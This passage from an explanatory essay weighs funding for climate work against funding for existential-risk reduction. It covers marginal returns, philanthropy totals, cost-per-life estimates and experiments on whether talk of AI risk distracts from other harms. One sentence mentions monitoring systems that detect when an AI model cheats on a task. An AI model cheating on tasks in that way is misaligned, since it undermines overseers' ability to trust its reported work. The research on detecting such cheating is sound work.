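| Ignore changes in probability smaller than 5 × 10^-16 | Lower existential risk | A cut in risk smaller than 5 × 10^-16 |
| Risk-weighted utility, with a 5% chance that survival turns out terribly | Lower existential risk | A terrible future more than 16 times as bad as the good one is good |

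Rejecting fanaticism therefore doesn't by itself favour the climate project. Monton's threshold would exclude Bostrom's most extreme example but not a 10^-8 cut in existential risk. Ignoring small changes favours the climate project most clearly, but this rule fails when a million people follow it. A low ceiling on value also ranks the climate project first, but it implies that events in ancient Egypt can affect which option is better.

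A government programme that lowered existential risk by a tenth of a percentage point would pass every threshold in the table. The disputes about fanaticism therefore matter most for individual donors, and for Bostrom's claim that even the tiniest cut in existential risk outweighs any ordinary good. Someone who lets a chance of 10^-8 decide also has to count chances of that size that favour the alternative. If the climate project also lowered existential risk by just over 10^-8, it would be the better choice on both counts.

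## What extra effort achieves, and whether the two causes compete

A donor with $1 million can only add to what others already spend on global warming or AI risk, so the donation's value depends on its marginal effect, the change that one more unit of money or work makes. That effect may be greater on a smaller problem. Suppose one disease kills ten times as many people as another but already gets a hundred times as much research money. The best researchers on the deadlier disease probably have grants already, so the next dollar may save more lives if it goes to the other one.

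### Why crowded fields gain less from an extra dollar

A common rule of thumb is that each doubling of spending buys the same amount of progress, because people fund the most promising projects first. If S is the yearly spending on a problem and a is the good that one doubling does, an extra dollar does

a ÷ (S × ln 2) ≈ 1.44 × a/S.

A field with twice as much money therefore gains half as much from the next dollar.

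To use the rule, a donor needs to know what each field spends. World climate finance first passed $2 trillion in 2024 and reached an estimated $2.1 trillion in 2025, according to the research group Climate Policy Initiative (2026). But more than $1.2 trillion of the 2024 total was private money, and households alone spent $332 billion on things like electric cars and heat pumps. Many of these buyers wanted the goods anyway or expected to profit from them, so the total is a poor measure of how much people sacrifice for the climate. India has asked for a closer look at the figure's scope and data, in *Methodological Considerations on the Climate Policy Initiative's Global Landscape of Climate Finance*.

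Donations are a fairer comparison. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that donors gave $11.7–18.4 billion to cut emissions in 2024, about 2.1% of global philanthropy. Foundations gave $6 billion of this, according to the Packard Foundation's *In conversation*.

The thirteen funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) expect to give a total of about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, compared with about $570 million in 2025. The total may count some money twice, because funders give to one another, and it excludes what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety work.

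With these totals, the rule gives the following effects for an extra $1 million:

| Existing spending | Yearly total | Share of one doubling's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety philanthropy | $1.85 billion (2026) | 0.078% |
| Climate philanthropy | about $15 billion (2024) | 0.0096% |
| All climate finance | $2.1 trillion (2025) | 0.00007% |

The last column doesn't show which cause is better, because a doubling may do far more good in one field than in the other, and nobody has measured what it achieves in either. If doubling AI safety philanthropy lowered the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, it would save 820,000 lives in expectation, counting only people alive today, or about 640 for each extra $1 million. Climate philanthropy is about eight times as large, so doubling it would have to save 6.7 million lives for an extra dollar to save as many lives there. That is between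 8% and 36% of the estimated 18.5–83 million deaths from warming by 2100. If doubling AI safety philanthropy lowered the risk by only 0.001 points, the climate money would have to prevent a tenth as many deaths, which looks much easier.

The rule is only an approximation. Solar panels became cheaper as manufacturers made more of them, so early spending on clean technology made later spending more effective. Countries that had paid nothing also benefited. Safety research may also need a minimum number of people and computers before it produces anything useful.

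GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, provides a rough check on the rule. It granted $418 million in 2025 and expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). If the rule held exactly, the least effective programme that GiveWell funds would now do about 42% as much good per dollar as before. The forum post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) explains that GiveWell lowered its threshold from eight times its benchmark to six, a fall of only a quarter. The value of an extra dollar may therefore fall more slowly than the rule implies, though a funder's threshold is a judgement and also reflects how much money it expects later.

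### Large budgets can still be too small

Rising emissions don't show that the climate already gets enough money, because emissions might have risen further without the spending. A town that hires more firefighters during a drought may still have more fires than the year before. *The Threat of Climate Change Is Exaggerated*, an essay by a student at the American University of Sharjah, points out that climate finance rose to an average of $579 billion a year in 2017 and 2018 while greenhouse emissions also rose, from 46.8 to 48.9 billion tonnes. The essay's conclusion that the world was spending more than the best amount doesn't follow from these figures.

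The Climate Policy Initiative estimates that climate finance must reach at least $6.2 trillion a year by 2035, up from $2.1 trillion in 2025. That requires growth of about 11% a year, but climate finance grew only 2–3% in 2025. Climate change is therefore still underfunded relative to governments' own goals, even though it is a crowded field compared with AI safety.

Averages also hide a lot of variation within each field. A million dollars for another solar farm in a rich country may change very little. The same million might do much more if it paid for research on how failed harvests could draw nuclear powers into war, a subject few climate funders cover. A donor's money can therefore achieve more in a good project in the more crowded field than in a mediocre one in the other.

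### How far neglect has lessened

In August 2012 Bostrom counted the papers on several topics in Scopus, a database of academic publications, to show how little attention researchers paid to human extinction. Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* reported his complaint that scholars wrote far more about "less-important topics" such as dung beetles. A later online check, *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?*, found that there were still more papers on dung beetles, but that the number on extinction could probably catch up.

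The comparison is memorable but a poor measure of neglect, because an epidemiologist can write about deadly viruses for a whole career without using the words "human extinction". Bostrom himself noted that much research deals with particular dangers, even though few scholars studied existential risk as a whole. That has changed somewhat. *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research* (2024), by Florian Jehn and colleagues, found 3,437 documents on global catastrophic and existential risk, and considerable growth over two decades. Its total can't be compared with Bostrom's because it used a different database and covered a wider subject.

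Money has grown much faster. The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its commitments appear in Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026):

| Year | AI safety | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | over $1 billion (expected) | over $150 million by September |

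If other funding had grown at the same rate, then under the doubling rule an extra dollar for AI safety would now achieve about a sixth of what it did in 2024. The field's neglect is a weaker reason to give now than it was two years ago.

The field may lack people more than money. Coefficient Giving reports that staff time is its main constraint, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post, a new grantmaker on its AI teams would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and without that person the money would usually sit in an account. The organisation has every reason to stress its need for staff in a post meant to attract applicants. But if the estimate is roughly right, a capable person who joins the field may achieve much more than a donor who gives another $100,000.

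More money may be coming. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the seven co-founders of the AI company Anthropic say they will give away 80% of their shares. Some of that money may go to causes other than AI safety. A donor who expects a large increase in funding in two years might do best to pay now for training and new organisations that could use the money well. This is part of Coefficient Giving's plan.

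### Telling whether the work succeeds

Engineers can measure the carbon dioxide from a power station, so they can tell whether emissions fell after it closed. It is harder to work out how many tonnes of emissions someone prevented. If a wind farm replaces a coal plant that was about to close anyway, the donor who paid for the wind farm prevented very little. But economists can compare countries that taxed carbon with similar ones that didn't, and repeat the comparison as more countries adopt a tax.

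Nobody can measure how well a programme reduces extinction risk by comparing outcomes, because there is only one humanity and it has survived so far. If a programme cut the yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.09%, the chance of surviving the next hundred years would rise from 90.5% to 91.4%. Because these chances are so close, surviving the century would be almost no evidence that the programme had worked.

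Safety researchers therefore rely on more immediate goals. They can test whether a vaccine protects against a whole family of viruses, or whether a monitoring system detects when an AI model cheats on a task. These tests can show that a tool works in the laboratory, but someone still has to guess how much it lowers the risk of a catastrophe. Climate policy has its own uncertainty at a later step, because economists disagree greatly about how much harm a tonne of emissions does.

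Safety work can also increase the risk. Researchers worried about AI helped to develop methods of training language models on human feedback, which made the models better at following instructions and much easier to sell. People with similar worries helped to found OpenAI and Anthropic, which now compete to build the most capable systems. Defenders reply that more careful developers can set standards for the rest if they lead the field. Nobody can check whether these companies have lowered the risk overall.

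Uncertainty about the direction of an effect can remove most of its expected value. If a project has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected reduction is

0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2

of that amount, a fifth of what its supporters hope for.

Bostrom warned in 2013 that people cannot learn from an existential catastrophe after it happens, so they have to act before they have good feedback. He thought that few institutions could do this well, and that leaders might use speculative fears to justify aggressive action, oppressive security agencies or restrictions on civil liberties. The result, he wrote, "could easily be a net increase in existential risk". He also worried that new money would flow to minor risks that established disciplines already know how to study. Demanding measurable results from every project would push more money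 toward those risks, but without that demand donors would have no way to tell valuable projects from useless ones.

### Two estimates of what money buys

John Halstead, whose low estimates of extinction risk from warming appeared earlier, also assessed climate charities in a 2018 report for Founders Pledge, which advises donors. He estimated that the Clean Air Task Force, an American group that campaigns for cleaner energy, prevents a tonne of emissions for about a dollar. Bilal and Känzig cite an average cost of about $80 a tonne. The group's cost is so much lower because a successful campaign can change what a whole industry does. The estimate depends most on how much credit the group deserves. If other campaigners would have won the same law a year later, the group only brought the benefits forward by a year.

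By contrast, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie assumed that the $250 billion biosecurity project whose value Thorstad recalculated would cut the existing risk by 1%. They did not derive that figure from evidence about vaccines or laboratories.

Both estimates can be turned into a rough cost per life. For climate, Daniel Bressler's work implies one extra death by 2100 for about every 4,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted. For the biological project, the calculation counts only the 8.2 billion people alive today.

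| Estimate | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| Climate campaign at $1 a tonne | $4,400 |
| Average emissions cut at $80 a tonne | $350,000 |
| Biosecurity, if the risk is 2% a century | $150,000 |
| Biosecurity, if the risk is 0.005% a century | $61 million |

The climate rows count only deaths, and Bressler assumed more warming than now looks likely. The biosecurity rows leave out future generations and the ordinary epidemics that the same spending would prevent. Even so, the best climate project here does far better for living people than either version of the biosecurity project.

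Benjamin Todd's more hopeful guess, $100 billion for each percentage point of risk reduction, reverses that ranking because it comes to about $1,200 for each living person saved. His figure differs from the one for biosecurity at a 2% risk by a factor of 125, and neither is based on observing what safety spending has done. The ranking of the two causes depends more on which figure is used than on anything known about the climate.

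### How much to spend on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) asks how much it would be worth paying to remove the existential risk from AI. He points out that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so he suggests that a comparable effort could be worthwhile.

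American officials value a life at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth

0.01 × $10 million = $100,000

per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger would arrive within twenty years, spreading this sum over the period gives $5,000 a year, or roughly 5% of GDP. In most of the cases that Jones tried in his full model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified even if future generations counted for nothing.

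His conclusion resembles Shulman and Thornley's, and it has the same weak point. The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole 1% risk, and Jones makes his result depend on how effective the spending is. American GDP is about $30 trillion, so 1% of it for twenty years would cost $6 trillion. With 340 million Americans at $10 million each, that pays for itself if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by about

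$6 trillion ÷ (340 million × $10 million) ≈ 0.18 percentage points.

If the risk is 1%, the programme has to remove nearly a fifth of it, and nobody knows whether $6 trillion of safety work would do that.

The comparison with COVID-19 also makes the case for spending on AI risk look stronger than it is. People knew how the virus spread, could see within weeks whether infections were falling, and could change course if they weren't. With AI, they would be paying for protection against a danger while still disagreeing about how it works.

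Still, Jones's figure of one per cent of American GDP is $300 billion a year, about 160 times what the funders on Manifund's list expect to give in 2026. Even if that is ten times too high, his argument supports a large increase. That doesn't mean the field could use $300 billion next year, since its largest funder can't hire enough people to hand out $1 billion.

### Less worry about smaller risks

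So far, money for one cause has been treated as money taken from the other. In a note to his 2013 paper, Bostrom suggests something similar about worry. He imagines that people have a fixed number of "fear tokens", so as they grow more concerned about existential risk, they should become less concerned about smaller risks, "such as a few thousand people dying" in a terrorist attack or a natural disaster.

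He makes this suggestion because he worries about oppressive security measures. If existential risk added to people's existing fears, governments might exploit the extra alarm, whereas moving fear from terrorism to extinction would keep the total steady. The note doesn't mention climate change, and his example involves a few thousand deaths, far fewer than researchers expect from warming. But a reader who classes climate change as an endurable risk could easily apply the same advice to it.

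Elsewhere in the paper, however, Bostrom hopes that environmental, peace and human-rights movements might also take up existential risk. If they did, concern for one problem would spread to the other. Whether concern spreads this way or the causes compete depends on how people behave, and he offers no evidence in his note that the two draw on a fixed pool of resources.

### People harmed now

Émile Torres, a philosopher who once supported longtermism and is now one of its harshest critics, argued in 2021 that Bostrom's reasoning encourages people to neglect climate change unless it threatens extinction. That neglect would mostly harm people in poor countries, who did little to cause the warming. Torres also quoted Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis, which suggested that saving a life in a rich country may matter substantially more than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal,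 because rich countries have more innovation and their workers produce more. A theory meant to count everyone equally could therefore direct help to the people who need it least if it were applied consistently.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp were more concerned with who decides. In *Democratising Risk*, also from 2021, they argued that the study of existential risk rests on a combination of beliefs that few people hold, including the total view, longtermism and great hopes for future technology. Even the definition of an existential catastrophe, they said, depends on what counts as humanity's potential, and a small, unrepresentative group has decided that. They wanted more varied research and a larger role for the public. Kemp later led the *Climate Endgame* paper, so he wasn't objecting to research on extreme risks as such.

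The funding figures support part of this complaint. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the AI safety money that Manifund expects for 2026, and most of its own funds come from two people, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the $63 million that another large funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, recommended in its main 2026 round. The second-largest expected giver, the OpenAI Foundation, owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it may have to fund work that would slow down a company it profits from. Some funders have tried to limit such conflicts. By default, Coefficient Giving passes any shares it acquires in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, and the Astralis Foundation refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees.

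Rich donors also have great influence over climate philanthropy, which ClimateWorks finds is heavily concentrated in the United States and Europe. A narrow group can still be right about a danger, since how deadly an engineered virus would be doesn't depend on who paid for the research on it. The donors' outlook does matter in choosing which dangers to study and which losses to call existential, the decisions that Cremer and Kemp most want to open to more people.

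A defender can reply to the charge about poor countries that human extinction would kill everyone in them. More than four in five people live outside high-income countries, so nearly 70 million of the 82 million expected deaths from a 1% risk of extinction would be there. This is a good reply for programmes that reduce the risk noticeably, but a weak one for Bostrom's smallest reductions. A cut of one millionth of a percentage point saves about 70 living people outside rich countries in expectation, and a farmer whose crops have failed could fairly ask why it should come first.

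One can also worry about extinction without accepting Beckstead's point, which concerns the side effects that saving a life has on the distant future. Someone who thinks justice requires helping the worst off first can reject that point and still want to prevent pandemics.

### Whether money for one cause comes out of the other

Coefficient Giving's funding for AI safety and its giving to the poor have both grown. If the causes competed for a fixed sum, the rapid growth of AI safety funding should have reduced the same funders' giving to the poor. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving announced a $1 billion gift to GiveWell; it had previously committed $175 million for the year, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*. The gift roughly matches its expected spending on AI safety.

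This example covers only one funder in an unusual year, and without its AI programme that funder might have given GiveWell even more. Coefficient Giving also warned that much of its future funding rests on "some extremely volatile assets", which the post's author takes to mean shares in AI companies. If so, a crash in their price would reduce funding for both the malaria programmes and the safety research.

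People in poor countries have far more to fear from government budget decisions than from donors who prefer AI safety. NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026) reports that official aid from rich countries fell by 23.3% in 2025, the largest annual drop on record, and that the United States accounted for 70% of the drop. Aid had been a little over $200 billion the year before, so the loss was close to $50 billion, more than twenty times this year's expected total for AI safety philanthropy.

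Spending on existential risk could still compete with climate policy if it reached the scale Jones recommends. A government that spent 1% of GDP on AI risk would have to raise taxes, borrow or cut something else. Martin and Pindyck's point that each large project makes the next harder to afford would then apply.

### Experiments on distraction

Attention might be scarcer than money. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* answers that editorial. Such critics usually mean that talk of extinction distracts from other harms of AI, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs.

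*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and questions each one. Critics say, for example, that frightening predictions bring AI companies more investment and make their executives more prominent. But ChatGPT's success explains the investment more simply, and more investment need not stop anyone from addressing current harms. The paper grants that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could be a real distraction, as could warnings that deal only with imaginary future systems and play down present damage.

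Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

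Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The main effects of reading about existential risk, compared with reading nothing, were:

| Rating | Experiment | Change |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | First | +0.28 |
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | Third | +0.25 |
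| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | First | +0.18 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | Third | +0.12, not significant |
| Immediate harms would matter (1–10) | Second | −0.42, borderline |
| Immediate harms would matter (1–10) | Third | +0.11, not significant |

"Not significant" here means not significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses. Testing many makes chance findings more likely, and the team had registered 69 in advance.

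The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe and, in the first experiment, slightly more worried about immediate harm too. The only sign that they distracted people from immediate harm was the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, and it did not reappear in the larger third one. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

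These results count against the claim that a reader who learns about extinction stops caring about bias or lost jobs. They are much weaker evidence about institutions. Reading five headlines once is unlike years of news coverage, and a person can rate every danger highly, whereas a minister with one hour of parliamentary time has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented social and environmental harms.

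The experiments also don't show whether warnings about AI reduce concern about climate change. Hoes and Gilardi say they measured the importance of other societal issues, but their article gives no result for it, and climate isn't among the harms they discuss. Researchers could test this directly by showing people the same headlines and then asking them to divide real money between AI safety and cutting emissions. They could also check whether newspapers and parliaments give the climate less attention in months when AI warnings are prominent.

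### Work that helps with both

Some projects serve both causes. Food reserves protect people against a failed harvest whether its cause is drought, nuclear war or a crop disease. A health service that detects new pathogens early will also notice when warmer weather brings malaria to a new region. Agreements between rival powers can reduce emissions or slow an arms race in AI, and the same diplomats may work on both. Funders concerned mainly with extinction sometimes pay for climate work too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, set aside $2–4 million for a climate round in 2026.

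*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from today's AI can make later catastrophes more likely. For example, AI-written propaganda could weaken a government's ability to respond to a pandemic or agree on a climate treaty. If so, work against present harms would also reduce existential risk. The paper describes how this might happen but does not estimate the size of the effect.

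AI also affects the climate directly. Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency, and AI has increased their consumption quickly since. AI can help to run power grids or design better batteries, so its net effect on emissions depends on how people use it and where the electricity comes from. Limits on the largest training runs, which some people want for safety reasons, would save power. A rule that data centres must supply their own clean electricity would cut emissions without making AI systems any safer.
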